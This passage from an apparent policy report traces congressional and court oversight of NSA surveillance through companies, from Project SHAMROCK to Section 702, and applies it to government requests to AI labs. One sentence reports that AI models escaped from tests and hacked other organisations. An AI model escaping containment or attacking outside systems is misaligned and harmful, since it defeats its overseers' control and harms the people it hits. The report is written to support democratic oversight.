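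Fully splitting the NSA would be slow, and the agency would still need people to defend its own networks. Moving certain decisions out of the NSA would be easier. NIST or CAISI could set the threshold for testing models, CISA could run the clearinghouse and the secretariat of the disclosure board, and the NSA could give each of them written advice that an inspector general could later read. The NSA would keep its experts and could still argue for keeping a particular flaw secret, but it would have to persuade people who gain nothing from using the flaw.

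## Oversight by Congress since the 1970s

Congress has more power over the NSA than any other outside body has. It sets the agency's budget, can compel witnesses to testify and can change the law. Congress barely used those powers during the agency's first two decades, when the NSA ran a programme much like today's informal cooperation with AI labs.

### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors could see every international telegram, and they gave copies of the relevant foreign ones to military intelligence. The Army wanted to keep getting copies as the war ended, so in August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York to ask ITT, RCA and Western Union, which carried most of the traffic, for them.

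A Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho later reconstructed these events in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, which reports that an ITT official "very definitely and finally refused". Western Union agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the copying illegal. The Army's representatives then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that didn't cooperate. ITT's president agreed, provided the attorney general found nothing illegal, and RCA's president also wanted to hear from the attorney general first. AI labs face similar pressure whenever a rival accepts terms they have refused.

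The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part because a 1934 law restricted the disclosure of messages. The executives were willing to ignore this advice if the attorney general would protect them. The committee never found proof that he did, but all three companies were taking part by early October.

In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal told ITT and RCA, on President Truman's behalf, that the work was essential and that they would not face prosecution, but he warned that he could not bind his successors. The next secretary, Louis Johnson, repeated the assurance in 1949. There is no evidence that the companies asked for another assurance after that, although the programme ran for another 26 years.

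A few members of Congress knew something of this. In June 1948 Forrestal's office told the chairmen of both judiciary committees about its position with the companies and asked for a change in the law. The Senate committee approved a bill in closed session, but not unanimously. Forrestal's representative did not want the matter debated on the Senate floor, and the bill died. Telling the chairmen did not restrain the officials, one of whom thought the effort had still given the administration enough support to continue as before.

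The programme later became much more intrusive. The NSA inherited it in 1952, and for years its staff sorted microfilm and paper tape by hand, with a volume that probably made it impossible to select telegrams by content. RCA then began storing messages on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search them by computer, including for the names of particular Americans. The companies never asked what the agency was extracting and apparently believed it took only foreign traffic. A lab could also underestimate what an agency extracts, because a better model can find far more in data the lab agreed to share years earlier.

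Few people knew enough to object. At the NSA, only the director, the deputy director and one manager were responsible for the programme. In 1968 a vice president of Western Union's international business found the agency's microfilm machine in the company's transmission room. The courier who collected the film said he worked for the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. By 1975 none of the companies could find a record of any agreement. They had decided at the outset to keep no documents, as the Church Committee heard at a public session that November.

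In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. Louis Tordella, the agency's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, testified that as far as he knew, no president after Truman had known about it. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended the programme on 15 May 1975. The NSA said the programme no longer produced valuable intelligence and the risk of exposure had grown.

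### The MINARET watch lists

From the early 1960s, other agencies gave the NSA the names of Americans whose international messages they wanted to see. In 1967 the lists grew to include people and groups in the civil rights and antiwar movements, whom officials suspected of acting under foreign influence. The NSA formalised the system in 1969 as Project MINARET. It told its staff to "restrict the knowledge" of the project and kept its own name off the reports. Documents declassified in 2013 show that the targets included Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and Frank Church himself.

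A separate list for drug investigations contained 450 Americans and led to about 1,900 reports. The narcotics bureau wanted to monitor some public telephones in New York but concluded it could not legally tap them. It asked the NSA to monitor the international lines instead, which gave the agency access to calls from all over the country.

Congress did not uncover MINARET while it was running. Henry Petersen, a senior Justice Department official, learned of it in 1973 because a criminal prosecution required the department to ask agencies about their surveillance. The NSA's new director, Lew Allen, had begun to doubt the program and stopped circulating the intercepted messages that August. In October, Petersen and the attorney general told the agency that its lists of names were of "questionable legality". Allen replied that the NSA had collected the Americans' messages as an "incidental and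 unintended act", although it had searched for those Americans by name. Agencies still use the word "incidental" for Americans' messages they collect under Section 702.

### How the Church Committee got the facts

Before 1975, small subcommittees of the armed services and appropriations committees oversaw the intelligence agencies. They met rarely and asked few questions. In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied illegally on Americans at home. The story came months after Watergate had forced President Nixon to resign, and Congress found it difficult not to act. In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up the Church Committee, which could issue subpoenas and eventually had more than a hundred staff.

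Only a few of those staff worked on the NSA. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider recalls that he was a 30-year-old lawyer when he and a colleague got the job of investigating the agency people considered the most secretive. Their lead came in May 1975, when a separate presidential commission gave the committee documents mentioning that the CIA had provided cover for an NSA operation that copied telegrams in New York. The CIA had rented the NSA an office in Manhattan, disguised as a business that processed television tapes.

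In June the NSA would not confirm the story. In July it said the subject was so sensitive that it would brief only Church and the committee's senior Republican, John Tower. Newspapers then published parts of the story, and the committee kept pressing. In early September the agency gave its first detailed account. Investigators could check it against documents and interviews with the telegraph companies.

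The Ford administration tried to keep the findings secret. Attorney General Edward Levi persuaded Church to postpone a hearing on the NSA, but Allen testified publicly about the watch lists on 29 October. On 6 November, Church read the SHAMROCK findings aloud in a public session, although the NSA objected and the administration refused to supply witnesses.

Even then, the committee did not have all the documents. The NSA had assured the committee in 1975 that it had examined all its SHAMROCK papers, but in March 1976 it reported finding another file, which a junior employee had kept. A month later, the Defense Department found nine more documents in the National Archives, which revealed the 1948 attempt to change the law. The new papers altered some details but not the main findings.

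The inquiry succeeded because it drew on several sources. Reporters had only fragments, the companies had forgotten most of the story, and a subpoena is of little use to investigators who do not know what to ask for. By comparing what each source knew, the staff could tell when the NSA's account was incomplete. The public hearings then made it harder for Congress to do nothing.

The House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights questioned the telegraph companies directly, without going through the agencies. The administration put intense pressure on it to curtail or postpone its work, but its *Hearing on the Interception of Non-Verbal Communications* (1976) records that executives of RCA Global and Western Union International appeared as witnesses on 3 March 1976. A committee that wanted to know what the NSA had asked of AI labs could also start by questioning the labs.

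### The Pike Committee

The House's main inquiry, under Otis Pike of New York, examined what intelligence cost and how good it was. Those questions were at least as important as the Church Committee's, but the Pike Committee was soon fighting the White House over who could declassify information. President Ford cut off its access to secret documents in September 1975 after it published a few words that officials wanted to withhold. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 against releasing the committee's report without the president's approval. Somebody leaked the report, and the Village Voice printed large parts of it.

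Church negotiated over access and let the NSA review a draft on SHAMROCK before he made it public. This delayed him, but the agency had no specific complaints about the draft's accuracy. Pike defended Congress's right to decide what to publish, but the House did not support him. Some of the Church Committee's files stayed closed for 50 years, until they became eligible for release in October 2026. The Senate Intelligence Committee has told the CIA to use AI tools to help speed up their release.

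### Permanent committees and their limits

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, and a 1980 law required intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant ones they were planning. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may instead tell only the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on the two committees.

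*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, helps explain why these committees often learn of problems late. It distinguishes "police patrols", in which a committee routinely inspects an agency's work, from "fire alarms", in which people outside the agency complain and the committee responds. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, which take less time and alert them to problems voters care about.

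Oversight that relies on complaints works well when the people affected know what has happened to them. A farmer who loses a subsidy will call a member of Congress, but someone whose telegram the NSA had read would not have known. Intelligence agencies therefore need more routine inspections than most agencies. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart showed why members have little reason to carry them out. The work takes years to learn and wins few votes, partly because members can't tell voters what they found. Few organised groups reward them for it, and other committees control much of the agencies' money.

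After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without FISA orders. For four years the White House briefed only a small group in Congress on the program. One member of that group, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Cheney in July 2003 that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities, and kept a copy of the letter in a safe.

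The rest of Congress and the public learned of the programme from the New York Times in December 2005. The next month, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service concluded that briefing so few members appeared to break the notification law, which allowed such limited briefings only for covert action. As in 1948, the administration could say it had told Congress, but the members who knew could do almost nothing.

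The intelligence committees can also investigate thoroughly. In 2009 the Senate committee began studying the CIA's detention and brutal interrogation of terrorism suspects, after the New York Times revealed that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages. The CIA insisted that they work in a building it leased and on computers it supplied.

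The staff found an internal CIA review that contradicted some of what the agency was telling the committee. CIA employees then searched the staff's part of the network to find out how the staff had got the review. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, revealed the search in a speech on 11 March 2014. The CIA's director, John Brennan, at first denied that the agency had hacked the Senate. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. A board he appointed recommended that nobody be punished.

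The committee published a long summary of its study that December, and in 2015 Congress limited interrogators to the methods in an Army manual. The change lasted, but the CIA's programme had already ended in 2009. The episode also matters for AI because the results of classified tests will be stored on government or company computers, and committee staff who examine them there will need a guarantee that nobody is watching their searches.

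### Requests that leave no order

In *All the President's Spies* (2008), the law professor Jon Michaels argued that the government often avoids oversight by making informal deals with companies such as FedEx and Western Union. A formal demand leaves an order that a judge can review or an official can report to Congress, but when a company agrees to help voluntarily, there may be nothing to review. Michaels wanted the law to require companies to disclose such cooperation, which would make them a check on the government.

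In a letter to the administration on 3 August, five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) described how the government had dealt with two labs in June, one through an order and the other through discussions. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. The two sides negotiated privately for 18 days before the department lifted the last restrictions. On 26 June OpenAI limited access to its newest model after what the letter called "discussions with the Administration".

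The senators could question the date, agency and legal power behind the order to Anthropic, but they could not point to any comparable order to OpenAI. They asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a lab to change a model, "formally or informally", and how officials record such requests. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the lawyers Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein called their analysis of the White House's approach "AI Governance by Phone Call".

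Three of the five senators, Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly, sit on the intelligence committee, and Warner is its vice chair. They still had to ask which officials decide on restrictions and what part the NSA plays, though they may have known some of the answers and wanted them on the public record. Nobody has to answer a letter from members of the minority party. The day after the letter, the White House met AI companies to discuss its finished testing framework, as Gioino (2026) reported, so the companies knew the rules while the senators were still asking for them.

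No law clearly requires an agency to tell Congress about an informal request to a lab. Suppose an NSA official calls a lab and asks it to hold back a paper on code-breaking for six months, and the lab agrees. The agency must report significant "intelligence activities" to Congress, but its lawyers could argue that the call was meant to protect American encryption, which is security work, not intelligence. If the call came from the White House or the Commerce Department, the duty would probably not apply. The White House order on testing does not require a report to Congress either.

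### Which committees can see what

Responsibility for AI in Congress is spread across many committees, so a single lab's dealings with the government can fall under several of them.

| Matter | Main committees | What makes oversight difficult |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and CIA use of models | Intelligence, armed services and appropriations | Most details are classified |
| Pentagon contracts with labs | Armed services and appropriations | The first agreements were exempt from the public spending database |
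| The NSA's classified model tests | Intelligence and armed services | The June order requires no report |
| CAISI's tests | Senate Commerce and House Science | These committees have no routine access to the NSA's results |
| Export restrictions on models | Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs | Officials can negotiate changes privately |

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and agencies still control who sees the most sensitive programmes. A member of the Senate Commerce Committee might know what CAISI found in a model but not what the NSA found. The intelligence committees could request both sets of findings and compare them.

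Even the congressional intelligence committees have trouble tracking what agencies spend, yet the House committee wants agencies to buy more AI before this is resolved. In July 2026 it approved a bill that would "significantly" increase funding for frontier models, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The unclassified text gives no amount. According to the same bill, a significant part of intelligence spending is missing from the budget documents agencies send to Congress. Only one intelligence agency has ever passed a financial audit without qualifications.

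### The pending intelligence bills

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its own bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May 2026. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists several new reports that the committee would receive:

- The director of national intelligence would report any "novel use" of AI before agencies deployed it.
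- The director would also review how agencies use AI to help select targets for lethal strikes.
- The NSA would assess whether the government's process for disclosing software flaws can cope with flaws in AI systems.

The requirement to report novel uses is the most valuable, because the committee could object before an agency started. But officials would decide what is novel. An agency that reported a tool for summarising intercepted messages might not report a much stronger model that later replaced it. Such a replacement could matter even if the use stayed the same, since SHAMROCK changed most when the NSA found a faster way to search the same telegrams. As summarised, the requirement also covers only AI that intelligence agencies use themselves, so it would not cover a request that a lab delay a model or stop research.

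Another section would set up a three-year trial in which the NSA shares intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies. The bill's text, published by Congress, limits the trial to companies that supply AI to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. The NSA could not exclude a company for its political views. But a lab that refused all government work on principle would miss warnings about spies trying to steal its models, even though the programme is meant to protect American AI.

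Companies in the trial could share the NSA's intelligence only with one another and with intelligence agencies, unless the NSA allowed wider sharing. The clause makes no exception for Congress, so read literally, it would stop a lab from showing a committee what the NSA had told the lab. Information the companies gave the government would be exempt from public disclosure. The NSA would have to report to the intelligence committees on how the trial had worked, but not until shortly before the trial ended.

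The bill would also weaken oversight. Senator Ron Wyden objected that it would end Senate confirmation for the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who advise on which secret activities are legal. The CIA's top lawyer could then take office without answering senators' questions about how they would interpret a term such as "lawful use".

Wyden also tried to change the classified annex, a secret part of the bill that sets spending and has the force of law. The Republican majority refused to consider his two amendments, ruling that he had missed a deadline. Wyden replied that he had filed them five days before the meeting. He said he could not remember the committee ever refusing to consider such an amendment in his more than 25 years as a member. He and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against the bill partly because of the activities at issue, which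 they could not describe. No public evidence shows that these activities involve AI. Any senator may ask to read the annex, but reading it is of little use if the committee will not debate it.

Neither bill had become law by early December. Congress often attaches the intelligence bill to the annual defence bill, as it did for 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the 2027 defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

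### The Congress that meets in January

When Democrats take control of both chambers in January, they will gain more power to investigate than to enact laws, because President Trump can veto bills but committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his approval.

In August 2026, 19 House Democrats asked the Republican speaker to schedule open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They were reacting to incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. Democrats will soon be able to schedule such hearings themselves. Members could then ask the executives what the government has requested from their companies since June, who made each request and whether anyone wrote it down.

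AI may partly solve the incentive problem that Zegart described. Voters care about their jobs and about models that hack hospitals, so a member can gain attention by questioning a lab's chief executive. But the same incentives will draw members towards jobs and accidents and away from the NSA's classified tests. Overseeing those tests will still require slower work in closed sessions, with staff who understand the models.

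Congress could make that work easier with a short reporting rule. Any federal agency that asked a lab to delay, alter or withhold a model, or to stop research, would have to put the request in writing and tell the intelligence committees within 30 days. The lab would have to send the committees its own account. An urgent request could take effect immediately, and the details could stay classified. Two separate accounts would help committee staff notice if one was incomplete, as the Church investigators did when they questioned both the NSA and the telegraph companies. The rule would need to cover the White House and the Commerce Department as well as the NSA, because otherwise officials could avoid it by having someone else make the request.

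## How courts have checked surveillance through companies

The telegraph companies in Project SHAMROCK had no one to ask whether copying telegrams was legal except their own lawyers and the officials who wanted the telegrams. In 1978, Congress passed FISA, which created a court that could answer such questions and gave companies a reason to insist on a court order.

### What FISA changed for companies

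After 1978, a phone company that received a request for a national security wiretap could ask for an order from the surveillance court, or for the attorney general's written certification that the law required no order. The company was safe from its customers' lawsuits only if it had one of these documents. A 1986 law added similar rules for stored messages and customer records, with minimum damages of $1,000 per customer. A company that unlawfully gave an agency the records of ten million customers could owe $10 billion.

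Customers cannot object to surveillance they do not know about, but the risk of a ruinous bill gave a company's lawyers a reason to object for them, even if the lawyers cared only about money.

### Inside the surveillance court

The chief justice appoints the court's 11 judges from the federal trial courts, and they take turns on duty in Washington for a week at a time. Reggie Walton (2013), then the presiding judge, explained in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee how the court reviews applications. The Justice Department sends a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. A court staff lawyer looks for weaknesses, often calls the department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge may then signal approval, ask for more facts, propose conditions, or call a hearing. The department can change the application, file it unchanged, or drop it.

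Normally only the government takes part in FISA court proceedings. Ordinary judges also hear only the government before approving search warrants and criminal wiretaps, but if prosecutors later bring charges, a defence lawyer can contest the evidence. Most FISA targets never learn that they were targets, so nobody ever argues their side.

Individual FISA orders for electronic surveillance covered fewer than 1,000 people in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). Section 702 had about 350,000 targets, whom a judge does not approve individually. The FBI made 29,203 requests that year by national security letter, which does not require a judge's approval. The court therefore closely reviews individual cases in only a small part of the surveillance that goes through companies.

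### What the approval rate shows

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court calculated that its review had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters from July to September 2013. Critics call the court a rubber stamp because it approves more than 99% of applications. In 2013 it denied none of the 1,588 applications that involved electronic surveillance, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2013 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Report*. But the department counts only final applications, and its lawyers often drop or rewrite an application after learning that the judge will refuse it.

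The counts for 2025 differ in the same way. The Justice Department reports that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance. The courts' administrators count from the drafts and include physical searches. They report that judges granted 157 of 257 applications as proposed, modified 82, refused parts of 15 and rejected three. High approval rates are also normal for criminal wiretaps. Walton noted that ordinary judges approved all but five of 13,593 wiretap requests from 2008 to 2012.

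The number of changes does not prove that the court is strict either. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an order as modified if the judge shortens it or adds a reporting requirement, so such an order may still give an agency nearly everything it wanted. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted in CIO, called the figures "practically useless" without knowing more about what the court objected to. Walton also disclosed that court staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week. Texas Public Radio (2013) observed that the court could cite its changes as proof of careful reading, while critics could cite the meetings as proof that it worked too closely with the government.

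The court's opinions are better evidence than its percentages, especially since Congress provided for outside advocates to appear before it. Under a 2015 law, the court must appoint one from an approved panel when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds this inappropriate. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to reviews of Section 702 procedures and added an exception for undue delay. The court and its appeals court made seven appointments that year and never used the exceptions.

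In January 2025 the court appointed an advocate to help it assess a classified surveillance technique the FBI wanted to use. It then refused the application because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each place or facility the FBI wanted to monitor (ODNI, 2025). The next month, the court rejected some of the NSA's and CIA's rules for Section 702 surveillance of the drug trade because they set too low a standard for keeping and searching information about Americans. The agencies raised the standard, and the court approved the rules in April, according to a later release from ODNI (2025).

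These are real refusals, although ODNI described the grounds for the February refusal as narrow. The advocates also have limited powers. They advise the court but do not represent the target, and they cannot appeal on their own.

### Warrantless wiretapping and the immunity of 2008

In October 2001 President Bush authorised a programme that wiretapped without warrants and collected phone and internet records in bulk. The NSA needed the phone companies' help, and sent them letters saying that the president had authorised the work. According to a 2007 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee, nearly all the letters added that the attorney general had found it lawful. One letter, which covered less than 60 days in 2004 when the Justice Department refused to approve part of the programme, relied instead on the opinion of the president's own lawyer.

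The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in January 2006, a month after the New York Times revealed the wiretapping. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, supplied documents about equipment in San Francisco that copied internet traffic into a secure room. The government argued in the case, *Hepting v. AT&T*, that even confirming the company's help would reveal a state secret. Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case in July 2006, finding that the government and AT&T had already disclosed enough in public and that no reasonable company could have thought the alleged dragnet was legal. Customers brought dozens of similar suits.

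Congress ended these suits with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008, which also created Section 702. The law required a judge to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified either that the company had acted on a suitable written request from the government or that it had not helped at all. The attorney general could keep secret which of the two applied. Walker could check only whether substantial evidence supported the certification. He dismissed the cases in June 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so no court decided whether AT&T had broken the law.

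The companies had a fair argument for protection. Soon after the September 11 attacks, they had acted on written assurances from the government, and secrecy kept them from using those assurances in their defence. Bankrupting a company for helping might also deter others from helping in a real emergency.

But immunity granted afterwards makes the next unlawful request easier to accept. Suppose a company's lawyers see a 10% chance that customers will discover a secret programme and win $10 billion in damages. The expected cost is $1 billion, which is a strong reason to ask for a court order. If the lawyers also think Congress is 90% likely to grant immunity, the expected cost falls to $100 million, and the agency's next contract might be worth more than that.

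But the 2008 law also protects companies that comply with a formal Section 702 directive, so a cautious company can now ask for one before helping. The law did not promise immunity for future help outside its procedures, but companies had seen that Congress could grant it retroactively.

### Bulk telephone records

The fear of lawsuits had already changed one part of the programme. After the New York Times story, a phone company told the NSA that it wanted a court order before supplying more call records, according to a leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general. The surveillance court issued one in May 2006, so FISA had worked as Congress intended. But the order was secret, and it covered the records of nearly all customers of the companies that received it.

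The law allowed the FBI to obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all call records were relevant because they included the calls of unknown terrorists, which the NSA could find only by searching the full set. The records contained phone numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. The court accepted the argument without writing an opinion explaining why.

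It did limit searches. An analyst had to start from a phone number that the agency reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism, and could then look at that number's contacts, their contacts and the contacts of those contacts. If each phone had been in contact with 75 new numbers, a single search could reach more than 420,000.

In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule since the start. An automated system had compared each day's new records with a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had passed the suspicion test. Walton wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He let the collection continue but required the agency to get the court's approval for individual searches, except in emergencies, a restriction that lasted until September. The NSA explained that no single person there had fully understood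 the system's technical design. An agency that searches its data with a model that somebody else trained could easily have the same problem.

The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the Guardian published an order to Verizon that Edward Snowden had leaked. The surveillance court wrote its first full legal defence of the programme that August, seven years after approving it. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *FISA Court Releases Opinion Justifying NSA Call Records Program*, the group's Jameel Jaffer objected that the opinion did not mention a landmark privacy ruling from the year before. He blamed a system in which judges met in secret and heard only from the government.

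In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent review body, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme, because the government's reading of "relevant" had almost no limit. At least 14 surveillance court judges had approved the same reading. Hearing both sides probably helped the appeals court reach its ruling, but it did not guarantee that result, since a trial judge in New York had also heard both sides and found the programme lawful.

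Congress banned bulk collection under this law in June 2015. Under the new system, the phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need a court order to obtain those linked to a particular suspect. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received under the system since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no right to have. It stopped using the system in early 2019, and the law behind it lapsed in March 2020. PCLOB calculated that the system had cost $100 million and had given the FBI unique information only twice.

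Bulk collection of call records lasted about 14 years, more than nine of them under court orders. The judges learned of violations of the search rules only when the government reported them, and they never rejected the legal theory behind the collection. The collection ended after a leak, a public lawsuit and a vote in Congress.

### Yahoo's challenge

The phone companies did not contest the bulk orders before the leak, but in November 2007 Yahoo refused a different demand, made in directives under the Protect America Act. This temporary law allowed agencies to collect, without a warrant for each target, the messages of people they reasonably believed to be abroad. The government wanted the content of messages as well as data about them, according to The New American.

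Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' constitutional right against unreasonable searches and that the law gave judges too small a role. In the middle of the case, the government changed the rules behind the directives. *The Shell Game the Government Played During Protect America Act Challenge* (2016), by emptywheel, recounts how the court had to ask for more argument on whether the law allowed such changes and whether the old directives were still valid.

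The government filed the updated rules in a secret appendix. Yahoo's lawyers had security clearances and asked for a copy with anything above their level removed, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did not order the government to provide one. Yahoo had a hearing, unlike most people affected by FISA, but it had to argue about the safeguards without being able to read them.

Yahoo lost in April 2008. The court refused to suspend the directives during an appeal, and Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. Timberg (2014) reported in *U.S. threatened massive fine to force Yahoo to release data* that the government had threatened a fine of $250,000 a day. The government also wanted the fine to double every week, so refusing for four weeks would have cost Yahoo about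 $26 million, and another four weeks would have added $420 million.

In August the surveillance court's appeals court upheld the ruling. The judges wrote that Yahoo had presented "no evidence of any actual harm", in a passage quoted in The New American's *NSA to Yahoo*. Yahoo could hardly have found such evidence, because only the government knew how it was using the messages. But the judges accepted that Yahoo could argue for its customers' rights, which mattered because the customers did not know there was a case.

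An unclassified version of the appeal ruling appeared in January 2009 without Yahoo's name. Officials confirmed the name in 2013 and released most of the court papers in September 2014. The transcript of the oral argument followed that November, according to ODNI's *Release of Oral Argument Transcript from the Protect America Act Litigation*. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Directives Pursuant to Section 105B* (2016) shows that the government was still handing over documents in April 2016. Marc Zwillinger, who represented Yahoo, later became one of the court's outside advocates.

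Timberg connected the case to PRISM, the programme through which the NSA obtains messages from American internet companies. Snowden's documents revealed PRISM in 2013. The Protect America Act had expired by the time Yahoo lost, but Section 702 replaced it and gave PRISM its lasting legal basis. Any company considering refusal could read in the published ruling that an unnamed company had tried and failed. In his 2013 letter, Walton could name no other company that had argued against the substance of a directive.

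The ruling still matters to AI labs. According to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a company that defied an existing directive after Section 702 lapsed would risk fines of $250,000 a day or more. The surveillance court had also held in Yahoo's case that directives could remain in force after the law authorizing them expired. McDaniel reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (June 2026) that people on all sides expected any new challenge to fail.

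### When companies resist

In *Surveillance Intermediaries*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook check the government because it depends on them for data. They can insist on formal orders and fight them in court, design products that are harder to monitor, and rally voters and legislators. His main example is Apple, which in 2016 fought an order to help the FBI unlock a terrorist's iPhone. He thinks this resistance improves democratic control when it brings surveillance before Congress and the courts, but can weaken it when a product's design blocks lawful surveillance.

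Rozenshtein argues that companies have both financial and ideological reasons to resist surveillance. The financial reasons are strongest when customers can see what a company does. In 2016 Apple could advertise its refusal to phone buyers around the world. Yahoo paid for its lawsuit and could not tell its users about it for years. That secrecy and expense make its challenge more impressive and help explain why no other company copied it. After the leaks in 2013, internet companies encrypted more of their traffic and sued for permission to publish figures on secret demands. In early 2014 a phone company finally challenged a bulk records order in the surveillance court, but it lost.

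*Developments in the Law* (2018), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, warns that these companies hold "extraordinary power" when they decide how to respond to the government. They can use that power to help the government or resist it, and a phone company that depends on federal regulators and contracts may prefer to help.

AI labs have some of Apple's reasons to resist, since many of their customers live abroad and confide in chatbots. But they also sell to the agencies, need export permission and submit models for testing. A lab might therefore contest a demand for users' chats, because customers would hear about the demand and resent it, but quietly accept a request to delay a piece of research. Customers would be less likely to notice the delay, and the lab would keep the agency's goodwill.

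### What the judges learn, and when

The surveillance court has no investigators, so it relies on the government to report violations. In 2011 officials told Judge John Bates that the NSA's collection from internet cables picked up whole bundles of messages if any one of them involved a target. As a result, the agency was acquiring up to 56,000 messages a year that Americans had sent one another inside the country. Bates ruled in October that the rules for handling these bundles violated both Section 702 and the Constitution. He complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had substantially misdescribed a major programme.

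The NSA tightened its rules, and Bates approved them at the end of November. The agency later deleted the older data. The correction was quick and meaningful, but the public did not see the opinion until August 2013, after the Snowden leaks and a lawsuit over access to it.

The court has continued to depend on such reports. In August 2024, Justice Department officials discovered that an FBI filtering tool was letting agents search Section 702 data without recording the searches. The tool bypassed rules that Congress had enacted only a few months earlier. The public learned of the violations from an opinion the court issued in March 2025, according to the Brennan Center. Compliance also shows signs of improvement. PCLOB found that the FBI followed the newest search rules 98.5% of the time, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, although that figure covers only the searches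 reviewers knew about.

On 17 March 2026 the court issued another opinion, which Wyden (2026) says describes "serious abuses" of Section 702. The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to release the opinion by 15 May, so that the facts would be public when senators debated renewing the law. The administration refused. Senators could read a classified summary in a secure room but could not discuss it with voters.

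The American Prospect (2026) reported that the government must publish significant opinions within 180 days, so the court's March order should have been public by the autumn. In December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still described it as unpublished. The judges may well have identified the problem and ordered a remedy, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

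### Why outsiders seldom get a ruling

Someone who suspects an agency is reading their messages can sue in an ordinary federal court, but must first show standing, meaning a real injury that the court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged Section 702 because their work involved talking to foreigners who were likely targets. The list of targets was secret, so they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was certain to do so soon, and the Supreme Court therefore ruled against them by five votes to four.

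The American Civil Liberties Union later got its ruling on bulk phone records because a leaked order supplied the proof of injury that the court required. The order named a Verizon company, and the group was that company's customer.

Even a plaintiff with standing can lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if its disclosure would harm national security. If the case cannot continue fairly without the evidence, the judge dismisses it. In 2021 an appeals court ended a lawsuit by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, for this reason, even though the foundation had shown that the NSA was probably copying some of its traffic. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that FISA's procedure for letting judges review secret evidence in private does not replace the privilege.

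The Islamic charity Al-Haramain came closer to winning than most plaintiffs. The government had accidentally sent the charity's lawyers a classified document that appeared to show surveillance of their calls. The lawyers had to return it, but they used public evidence to persuade Judge Walker in 2010 that the wiretapping was illegal. An appeals court reversed the award of damages two years later because Congress had not allowed such a suit against the government.

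Criminal defendants can also challenge surveillance in court, because prosecutors must tell them if evidence came from FISA surveillance. In the Clapper case, the government told the Supreme Court that defendants would get this notice under Section 702. Prosecutors had not been giving it, and began only in October 2013. The rule does not help the much larger number of people whose messages an agency reads but who are not charged.

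### A partnership that produces no order

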